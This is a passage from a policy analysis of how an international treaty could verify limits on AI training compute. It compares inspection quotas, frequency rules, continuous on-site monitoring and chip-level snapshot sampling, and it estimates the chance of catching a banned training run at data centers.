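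Whatever the unit, a treaty should count all of a facility's compute, including chips that are idle or serving customers, because the operator could switch them to a banned run the day after inspectors leave. The reactor table in INFCIRC/66 offers a precedent. It uses whichever is largest of the material on site, the annual throughput, and the most weapons-usable material the reactor could produce in a year.

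The same caution applies to utilization. At u = 0.4, a site with 1,000 H100s needs 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, but by Scher and colleagues' figures it could do so in about 12 days by running the chips at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the draft counts low-precision operations in full, so an operator can reach the limit sooner by using them. A treaty that assumed u = 0.4 would set the gap between visits more than twice as long as it should be for an operator who trained this way.

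### Splitting a campus

If a treaty sorts facilities into size tiers, operators have a reason to stay just below a boundary. Suppose, in a hypothetical scheme, that sites with 100,000 or more H100-equivalents receive 12 visits a year, sites with 10,000 to 99,999 receive one, and smaller sites receive none. An owner of 100,000 could register them as 11 sites of about 9,100 each and avoid routine visits entirely. The reactor table in INFCIRC/66 has the same weakness on paper. Inspectors have access at all times to a reactor with 61 effective kilograms, but they make no routine visits if the same amount is spread over 61 reactors. No operator would build 60 extra reactors to avoid inspection, but a data center campus often already consists of several similar buildings, and dividing it may take little more than listing separate addresses and companies on the forms.

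The obvious reply is to count connected buildings as one facility. Scher and colleagues already do this for declarations. They count the links between machines as fast if the links together carry more than 25 gigabits per second. They chose that speed because it exceeds ordinary internet connections outside data centers, so the rule would not cover people's home computers.

A definition written for declarations may be too broad for scheduling visits. Large cloud companies have links much faster than 25 gigabits per second between data centers in different cities, so the definition, read literally, could count a company's entire national network as one facility. Inspectors would know to visit it often, but not which buildings to enter. Negotiators could instead count buildings on the same campus as one facility, and add distant buildings only if their connection is fast enough to make joint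 training practical. The speed required will change as training methods improve.

The IAEA's definition of a "site" suggests another test. According to the IAEA's glossary, a site includes the installations that provide essential services to a nuclear facility. The data center equivalent would be buildings that share a power substation or a cooling plant, which are hard to disguise and expensive to duplicate. The state draws the boundary of a nuclear site, but for data centers a wider boundary means fewer visits, so it would be safer to let the inspectorate decide.

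A second reply is to abolish the tiers. If the number of visits rises in proportion to compute, splitting a site does not reduce the total. Under the formula, one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would receive about 13 visits a year, and ten sites with 10,000 each would share the same 13. Working together, the ten sites would need 29 days for a banned run. Inspectors who spread their visits evenly over the year would reach one of the ten every 29 days. A joint run would therefore face about as many visits as a run at a single site, provided that a visit to one building can reveal what all ten are doing.

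A square-root rule would even penalize an operator for splitting its compute among more sites. Under the formula for plants with plutonium, one plant with 10,000 effective kilograms can receive 3,000 person-days of inspection a year, while ten plants with 1,000 each can receive almost 9,500 in total. An operator who wanted less inspection would combine its sites. This is an advantage of the square root, although inspectors would spend less time at each separate plant than at the combined one.

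Operators could also exploit having separate sites by moving hardware or training runs between them. Nuclear inspectors worry about "borrowing", in which two facilities pass the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA responds by inspecting both facilities at the same time or within a short period, and inspectors could do the same with neighboring data centers. A training run is easier to move than hardware, since an operator can save the model's parameters and copy them to another site over the network. If a frequency rule came with a published calendar, an operator could use the dates to keep a run in whichever building the inspectors had just left.

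### When thresholds go out of date

Better chips are the easier problem. If an operator replaces 10,000 H100s with 10,000 chips that are each four times as fast, t falls from 289 days to 72, though the building looks the same. The site's tier would not change if it were based on the number of chips, but a rule written in H100-equivalents adjusts automatically as long as the register is current. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires advance notice of transfers, so the inspectorate could raise the site's visit frequency before the new chips arrived.

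Better training methods are harder to deal with, because they change what a given number of operations can produce. Scher and colleagues point out that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which would shrink the clusters that a treaty has to monitor just as fast. In the example, if H shrinks threefold each year to keep the same abilities out of reach, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 289 days for a banned run in the first year, 96 in the second, 32 in the third and 11 in the fourth. The matching number of visits rises from about one a year to 34, even though the site has added no chips.

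Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A similar discovery would reduce the 289 days to about 40, and inspectors might not learn of it until someone had used it. Compute-based frequencies are therefore reliable only while research restrictions hold or progress is gradual enough for the treaty to keep up.

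Regulators have sometimes planned to raise their thresholds instead. Belfield wrote that the 10^26 threshold was meant to rise over time so that it would continue to affect only a small number of frontier systems. A government that wants to examine the newest models before release can raise its threshold as the whole industry grows and ignore abilities that have become common. But a treaty that forbids a particular level of ability has to lower its limit as reaching that level takes less compute. If the limit rose, a facility of constant size would receive fewer and fewer visits as it became more able to produce what the treaty bans.

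The rule would therefore need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and contrast this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 1997 protocols still largely fit. Renegotiating the whole agreement every year would be unworkable, but nuclear agreements show how to avoid that. Under INFCIRC/153, a state and the IAEA can agree to change the maximum inspection figures once the agency's board has found the change reasonable. Many of the practical details are in separate arrangements that the two can revise without amending the main agreement.

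An AI treaty could keep its visit frequencies in a similar annex, but each change would still need agreement. Under the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to discuss it. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction of the threshold into the treaty and require consensus to stop it, so that a deadlock would lead to more visits.

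## The case for continuous monitoring with visits as a backup

A site that receives 12 two-day visits a year goes unobserved for the other 341 days. A frequency rule shortens the gaps, but for the very largest data centers it requires visits so often that inspectors might as well be stationed there permanently. Some proposals would therefore have people or instruments observe declared data centers all year, and use visits mainly to check the instruments and investigate anything suspicious. If this approach is right, the number of visits is secondary.

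### Monitored or switched off

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster of chips. The treaty's technical body chooses the methods and can change them. Its options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips, some of which could disable a chip remotely. It can also restrict how the chips run, for example by slowing the links between them so that they can serve a finished model to users but cannot train a new one.

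If the technical body decides that these methods cannot provide enough assurance at a site, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments keep checking that they stay off. An operator who wants to use its chips therefore has a reason to make them easy to verify. Under a quota, a data center that inspectors cannot properly check keeps running until someone finds a violation. Checking that chips are off is also much simpler than checking what they compute, since 100,000 H100s stop drawing 70 megawatts when they are switched off.

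Scher and colleagues insist on verification at the site because they think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that chip owners could use to bypass it. The owner keeps the hardware in its own building and may have help from a national intelligence service. Until remote monitoring matures, Scher and colleagues see a choice between monitoring the chips continuously on site and keeping them turned off.

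The draft would allow sensitive sites, such as military data centers, to have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. It predicts that this will make the treaty easier to accept but acknowledges that some states may find it unfair. The arrangement also has a technical weakness, because the treaty would depend most on automated instruments at the sites where a government has the most to hide and the most skill at defeating them.

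*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, though not necessarily permanent ones, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the Article VII arrangement technically sufficient to prevent violations at declared sites, because the operator can always cut the power to a whole building from a single point. But the operator may be working for the government that other states suspect. Instruments could show within minutes that the chips were running again, but those states would still have to make the host switch them off. The paper does not cover enforcement or legal and sovereignty obstacles.

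### What a count of treaty mechanisms shows

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favor continuous monitoring with inspections as a backup, but they base their argument on older treaties. Their Uppsala database sorts 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015, by whether the inspectors come from the states themselves, a body created by the treaty, or an existing organization. States inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors (those who work for a treaty body or another organization) handle 47% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

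The proposed global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus any measurements that operators volunteer. The proposal also includes on-site inspections, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger challenge inspections without any government having to make an accusation. States have historically avoided requesting challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron.

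This is much looser than Article VII. A banned job run on declared chips with normal electricity use might leave no trace in grid or export data. Only measurements from inside the building would be likely to expose it, and operators provide those voluntarily under the Uppsala plan. Inspectors would therefore have more to do on visits than under Article VII.

The ratio of eight or nine to one comes from a small sample. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analyzed the same 99 mechanisms and found that institutions account for 21% of them. That makes about 21 institutional mechanisms and 78 in which states inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't report the counts behind the ratio, but a hypothetical example shows how easily it could change. If 7 of the 21 and 3 of the 78 used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7. One more case among the 78 would reduce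 it to 6.5.

A count of treaty clauses also shows only what negotiators agreed to. It counts an unused clause the same as one that kept inspectors at a factory for years, and it doesn't show whether cameras caught more cheating than visits did. Institutions may use more remote monitoring because of what they monitor. Nuclear material in a sealed store stays still, and the shock from an underground test reaches sensors on other continents. Rival states have also monitored each other remotely with their own satellites, and all ten clauses in the database that protect such surveillance from interference are in bilateral treaties.

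The count is still good evidence that governments have accepted permanent monitoring equipment when an institution runs it. It is weaker evidence that two rivals would let each other install sensors in their buildings, which is closer to what the United States and China would have to do.

### Residents, cameras and seals

But rivals have accepted each other's resident inspectors. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory.

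Inspectors stayed outside the factory to protect its secrets, and this worked because a missile has to leave through the gate. The operator of a data center can send a trained model out over a fiber-optic cable or use it inside the building. Inspectors at the gate could track chips going in and out and learn something from the data center's power use and heat. Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance about what the chips are doing would probably also require people, cameras or other equipment inside.

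They cite two American precedents for constant supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are on site. The slaughterhouse rule is the closer match for Article VII, since work stops if nobody is there to check it. Both show that private companies can operate this way. But these companies answer to their own government, and a Chinese inspector in a Virginia data center would be much harder to accept.

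The IAEA has the most experience with monitoring instruments. It uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote. A seal on a container of plutonium only has to show that nobody has opened the container. A seal on a cabinet of AI chips could show that nobody had removed or replaced them, but the chips could carry out a banned training run with the cabinet closed, so monitoring a data center also requires measurements of the computing itself. Even with these instruments, the IAEA still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility.

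### Cost, secrets and political price

Resident inspectors are practical only if there are few sites. Two at each of 40 data centers would be 80 people, nearly as many as the roughly 100 who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention worldwide, and 1,000 data centers would require 2,000. Two people per site also could not cover the nights, because staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. Recruitment would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI development may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector guarding a cable doesn't need a frontier engineer's skills, but the inspectorate would need at least a few people who could recognize a disguised training run.

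Instruments might cost less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims for equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At that price, the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s are worth $3.1 billion, and 1% would be $31 million. For a cluster just above the draft treaty's declaration threshold, 1% would be about $5,000, which wouldn't pay an inspector for a month. Continuous monitoring is therefore much easier to justify at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as violations require less compute, because more owners will be able to commit them.

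Governments and companies would also worry about their secrets, which Cankaya's system tries to keep inside the building. Network taps copy the traffic between the machines. The operator keeps the full record, and the other side receives only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to a record without revealing it. Later, the other side picks a random sample of records, which the operator must load into an isolated computer on site. An altered record would no longer match its hash. The isolated computer reruns the work and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose. If this works, it could reveal less than foreign engineers would see on a walk through the server rooms. But Cankaya thinks the equipment would still need physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even guards, because no seal can yet be trusted against a capable state.

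The political objection is harder to answer. A government that would accept 18 short visits a year to its data centers, the number allowed under New START, might refuse to let foreign inspectors live there. A less strict arrangement is more useful if it is the only one states will sign. Yet weak verification also draws political opposition, as Kennedy found when opponents attacked his inspection terms. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can verify it.

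The choice between continuous monitoring and occasional visits depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. If the limit is high, occasional visits to most sites may provide a reasonable share of the assurance that continuous monitoring would, with much less political resistance. If the limit is as low as in the Scher draft, visits alone would provide too little assurance, even if every government accepted them.

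### Equipment in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Physical inspection is ready to use, but it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chips, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips have them. Software can already recognize AI training from data such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who try to disguise their work.

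Such tests have now begun, on a small scale. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed*, the startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers as a test site for a government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring and publish the results. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds monitoring hardware and so has an interest in the field's success, is preparing a pilot that reruns declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The experiments in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) use measurements of the electric current an H200 draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, but the device is still a schematic design.

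*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centers as relatively established, and as invasive mainly during setup. A camera can help confirm that chips are where the owner says they are, but a rack looks much the same on video whether it is training a model or serving one.

Nobody has yet shown that instruments can verify what a data center with 100,000 chips is computing when its owner wants to deceive them. That could change fairly quickly. Cankaya wants a system of existing components that states could install within weeks or months, and in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. But if a treaty to pause training took effect today, it would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, as David (in Somerville) concludes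 in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). David disclaims expertise, but the conclusion fits what Scher and colleagues wrote a year earlier.

### The visits that remain

Even a fully monitored data center would need visits. Cankaya would have inspectors occasionally check a random sample of the monitoring equipment to confirm that sensors work as specified, seals are intact and nobody has swapped a device for a copy. How often they should check depends on the site's compute and on how reliable and tamper-resistant the equipment is. How soon a broken sensor must be repaired depends on how fast the site could finish a banned run. At the largest sites, inspectors would have to arrive within a day or so, or the operator would have to switch off the chips.

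An annual quota suits repairs badly because sensors break at unpredictable times, and if repair visits counted toward the quota, a host could use it up by damaging sensors. A quota is also a poor fit for alarms. A mismatch between a record and its rerun may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. A system that made a million checks a day and gave one false alarm per million checks would produce 365 false alarms a year, about 20 times New START's annual inspection quota. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps for investigating a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice. The early steps would have to resolve most alarms, with visits only for those that remained unexplained.

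Quotas and frequency rules have a larger role at small data centers, where full-time monitoring costs too much for the risk involved. They would matter most in the treaty's first years. Ansari estimates that counters built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Retrofitted equipment could arrive sooner, but it has not yet passed a full-scale test. Until one of these is ready, a government that refuses both resident inspectors and a shutdown can only be monitored through periodic visits, even at its largest data centers.

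## Whether visits can catch a training run that lasts weeks

Without trustworthy records, a visit can expose a banned training run only while it is in progress. The odds of catching it depend on how long the run lasts, how often inspectors visit, and whether the operator can predict the visits.

### How long frontier runs take

Developers train a large language model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict text from an enormous dataset. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, they train the pretrained model to follow instructions or solve problems.

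Recent figures for how long pretraining takes are rough. In a November post about OpenAI's pretraining, the pseudonymous forum user gw wrote that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Later training stages are harder to time because developers can split them into many separate jobs.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, studied 38 frontier language models and found that training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods.

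A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. Suppose a developer must finish a run by a fixed date and starts L years before it. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's total progress is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are a threefold yearly gain from methods and a 1.35-fold yearly gain from hardware, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

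Epoch AI expected frontier training runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If gw's figure is right, they will reach it later than May 2027. Run lengths that start at three and a half months and grow 1.4-fold a year would not reach the limit until mid-2029.

These figures describe companies that had no inspectors to avoid. An operator planning a violation could use more chips and finish sooner, leaving inspectors less time to catch the run. The examples below therefore mostly use a 60-day run, a little over half the usual length.

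### Visits at random times

Suppose inspectors visit a facility v times a year on average, and a visit is equally likely on any day, whenever the last one was. The chance that nobody comes on a given day is about 1 − v/365. The chance that nobody comes for L days in a row is that number multiplied by itself L times, which is close to e^(−vL/365). The chance of at least one visit during a run of L days is therefore

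P = 1 − e^(−vL/365)

| Length of run | 1 visit a year | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 7% | 21% | 120 |
| 30 days | 8% | 28% | 63% | 28 |
| 60 days | 15% | 48% | 86% | 14 |
| 120 days | 28% | 73% | 98% | 7 |
| 260 days | 51% | 94% | over 99% | 3.2 |

The last column is 840 divided by L, because a 90% chance requires vL/365 to equal the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Halving a run's length doubles the number of visits inspectors need.

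If inspectors visited each data center about once every two years, the rate under New START, they would have an 8% chance of visiting a particular one during a 60-day training run.

### Fixed dates and random dates

Evenly spaced visits, if frequent enough, can catch a long training run with fewer inspections than random visits. Seven a year leave 52 days between visits, so inspectors are certain to arrive during any unbroken 60-day run. Random visits would need to number 14 a year for a 90% chance of catching the same run. But with six evenly spaced visits the gap is almost 61 days, and an operator who knows the dates can start a 60-day run as soon as one team leaves and finish before the next arrives.

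Even the seven visits work only if the operator doesn't pause the run. An operator who knows the date of a visit can save the model the night before, give the chips a lawful job while the inspectors are there, and resume when they leave. It could spread a run of any length over the year this way. Pausing does not help against random, unannounced visits, because the chance of being caught depends on the total number of days spent training, however the operator divides them.

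Inspectors can combine regular and random visits by visiting once in each calendar month, on a random day. An unbroken run of 61 days or more always includes a whole calendar month, and therefore a visit. Twelve visits a year on entirely random dates would miss 14% of 60-day runs. Under the monthly scheme, however, an operator inspected on the third knows that there will be no more inspections that month. A few extra unscheduled visits would remove that assurance.

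An annual quota has the same weakness, but it affects every operator in the country. If inspectors use their last visit in October, operators have until January to complete a run without routine inspections. Inspectors can prevent this by keeping a visit in reserve until the end of December, but they might never use it.

### Being there is not enough

The calculations so far assume that inspectors who arrive during a banned run will recognize it. If they recognize it with probability d, independently on each visit, the effective visit rate falls from v to d × v. If d is one half, the number of visits needed for a 60-day run rises from 14 to 28.

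Inspectors would have difficulty recognizing a weeks-long training run because a lawful AI developer's chips do many kinds of work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence that became available after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Before the final run that produces a named model, companies use computation for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. An inspector who finds thousands of chips training something would have to work out whether they were running one of many small experiments or were partway through one enormous run.

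Advance notice is an even bigger problem. Under New START, the host had up to 24 hours to get inspectors to a site after they named it. That was too short to hide a missile silo, but a data center operator could probably save a model and load another job in that time. Developers already save copies during training so they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Without records, d could be close to zero for any visit the operator hears about a day ahead, which would make the percentages in the table far too high. Inspectors would need either access within minutes or evidence that the operator cannot remove.

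### When the evidence outlasts the run

If a run lasts L days and leaves a reliable trace for R days after it ends, inspectors have L + R days to find it instead of L. With records that last a year, one random visit a year has a 69% chance of catching a 60-day run, up from 15%. Four visits a year raise the chance to 99%. Predictable dates also become much less of a problem. If inspectors come on the same day every year and the records cover everything since their last visit, the operator can't avoid detection by timing a run between visits.

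The disadvantage is that inspectors might not discover the run until almost a year after the operator finished it and copied the model elsewhere. Records can deter a government that fears exposure, but they cannot stop one that only needs to finish the run before inspectors discover it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for such records. Each AI chip would run approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also save a hash of that copy, either in chip memory that only the firmware can write to or on a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a fake model just before each copy.

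The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, match their serial numbers, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce a transcript that explains each hash. As in Cankaya's design, an isolated computer would rerun a few segments to check that the transcript is genuine. Inspectors need to find only one chip with a trace from the banned run to expose it.

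The plan requires physical inspection. Shavit assumes that a capable owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector can find.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

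- p is the desired chance of catching the run.
- H is the size of run that inspectors want to catch, in FLOP.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the total number of chips the owner has, at all its sites.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its discovery.

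If the chips run at full speed, the run needs H/(aT) of them, so a chip drawn at random took part with probability H/(aTC). The term 1 − e^(−f × Tm), called w below, is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. At one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, w is 95%. The product of the two probabilities is the chance that one sample exposes the run. The logarithms convert this into the number of samples needed to expose the run with total probability p, and the factor Tm/T divides those samples among the monitoring periods that the run covers.

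When each sample has only a small chance of success and p is 90%, the formula simplifies to

samples per year ≈ 840 × aC / (H × w)

The 840 is the same number as in the visit formula. H/(aC) is the number of days the owner's entire stock of chips would need to perform the run. Sampling one chip is like randomly visiting a tiny part of that stock.

The length of the run, T, has dropped out of the formula, which is the main advantage of sampling chips over visits. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at full speed. Over 30 days it needs about 38,600 chips, of which about 36,700 would hold a snapshot. Finishing in three days takes 386,000 chips. Only 26% of those would hold a snapshot, but that is still about 100,000 chips, so each sample is almost three times as likely to expose the run. With 12 random visits a year, the same change would cut the chance of a visit during the run from 63% to 9%.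 Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time never helps the owner evade sampling. He also finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

A snapshot saved before a training run reaches H can't prove that the run went on to reach H, because the owner could have stopped there. The 90% guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice H. Inspectors must set H at half the treaty limit to have the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches the limit, and this doubles the number of samples they need.

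### The 2023 estimate and today's chips

In 2023, Shavit imagined a future with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, inspectors would need to take about 232,000 samples a year. He assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

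The world has since passed that computing capacity, equal to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. The total sold had roughly tripled that year, an increase of about 13 million. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues through December, 2026 will add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which gives almost the same total.

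The table uses a round 50 million H100-equivalents, with Shavit's snapshot rate, 30-day period and 1,000 chips per inspector.

| H, in FLOP | Samples a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 10^25 | 380,000 | 380 |
| 10^26 | 38,000 | 38 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 7,600 | 8 |

The bottom row matches the largest training run of known size, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Newer models have probably used more, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI has limited data on closed models since early 2025. The bottom row would need only eight inspectors for the whole world. The top row, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would need more than 13 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had.

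These figures are approximate. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% range that spans about a factor of two. The estimates also compare chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Shavit used 16-bit. For most chips the ratio to an H100 is similar either way, but if an operator trains in 8-bit, inspectors need about twice as many samples. Inspectors would also have to sample chips in proportion to their speed. Otherwise, an operator could concentrate a run on a few very fast chips.

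A single company is much easier to check than the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With H at 10^26, inspectors would need about 1,300 samples a year from a fleet that size. But Shavit warns that a government could make several firms contribute a few chips each to one run, so an international inspectorate would have to sample all the firms' chips as if they had one owner.

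Better training methods quickly increase the number of samples inspectors need. The AI company Magic, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The run used around 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3 used in 2020. To catch runs that small, inspectors would need about 24 million samples a year, so sampling is practical only while dangerous models need very large runs.

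### Whether the records exist

No chip on the market keeps the records that Shavit's plan requires. Some parts of the plan have precedents, such as the firmware Nvidia has used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But Ansari estimates that even tamper-resistant counters, which are simpler than a system that saves parts of a model, are years from widespread use.

Shavit lists other obstacles. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs. In 2023 he knew of no simple way for firmware to tell these apart from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Researchers had already fooled early methods for checking training transcripts. Chips sold without the necessary security features might never get them.

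Equipment that records activity from outside the chips, such as Cankaya's network taps, could be ready sooner than on-chip recording, and inspectors could check its records long after a run. Until such equipment is ready, inspectors have only the operator's own logs, which the operator can change.

### Samples from the wrong building

A small quota of visits can miss a training run even if every chip keeps perfect records, because inspectors can read only the chips they can reach, and a run confined to one data center leaves no trace on chips elsewhere.

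Suppose a country has 40 equally large data centers and carries out a banned run on every chip in one of them. If inspectors could sample chips at random from the whole country, each sample would have a 1 in 40 chance of revealing the run, and 91 samples would give them a 90% chance of catching it. But those chips would come from about 36 different sites. If a quota allows only ten visits, inspectors have at most a 25% chance of visiting the right site, even if they examine 10,000 chips at each one. The quota matters much less for a run spread over all 40 sites, since inspectors could find traces at any of them.

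AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, so Shavit suggests that the owner could instead send the servers holding the selected chips to a neutral site for inspection, after taking out the storage drives and other sensitive parts. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter the data center. A treaty could then limit visits strictly and still let inspectors sample chips from every facility. The owner would know which chips the inspectors had chosen, but could not erase the records without leaving signs of tampering, provided the hardware worked as intended.

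Chips in the same server have usually worked on the same job, so inspectors would learn little more from all eight chips in an H100 server than from one. To provide 91 samples, owners would therefore have to ship 91 servers, worth about $23 million at 2025 prices, and each would be out of service until it returned. Worldwide, with H at 10^26, owners would have to ship about 100 servers a day. Inspectors would still need to visit data centers to look for chips missing from the register, because a random draw from the register cannot select them.

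For the country with 40 data centers, keeping records makes more difference than any plausible change in the quota. With New START's 18 visits a year and no lasting records, inspectors have a 7% chance of being present during a 60-day run at one site. If the chips keep trustworthy records for a year, 18 visits to different sites raise the chance of catching the run to 45%. If the country also ships sampled chips to a neutral site, 91 sampled chips raise the chance to 90%, and inspectors need to visit data centers only to check the register. Without the records, the same 90% chance would require about 14 random visits a year to each of the 40 sites, or 560 in all, and the operators could have no warning of them.

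## Fast construction and unequal national compute stocks

The number of data centers changes from year to year and differs greatly between countries, so the same quota can give high coverage in one year or country and low coverage in another. A frequency rule avoids this problem, but the total number of visits can become very large.

### How many data centers there are

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers, with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had about 1 million. The top five together had 4.9 million, about a tenth of the roughly 50 million that manufacturers will have sold worldwide by the end of the year.

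Nobody has published a complete list of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If the untracked sites were the same average size as the tracked ones, there would be about 215 sites in the world. The untracked sites are probably smaller, because Epoch AI is more likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts, so the real number is probably higher.

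The number of declared facilities also depends on what a treaty counts. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a separate database of more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A treaty with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents could cover some data centers that few people would think of as AI facilities.

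Total compute grows about 2.6-fold a year. The record for compute at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of this growth happens at existing sites. Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, and the latter figure had doubled by November.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) estimates how long a new 100-megawatt data center takes to begin operating after its announcement or the start of construction. The American projects in its sample averaged 13 months if they had their own power plants and 25 if they relied on the grid. For future projects, the paper raises these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because the wait for a grid connection has lengthened. It estimates 39 months for a site on the Indian grid and assumes that every site needs another year to reach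 full capacity.

Some companies build much faster. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, xAI turned a disused industrial building in Memphis into the first Colossus data center in about 122 days and doubled it in another 92. An annual count of facilities under a treaty could miss the project until it had 200,000 chips.

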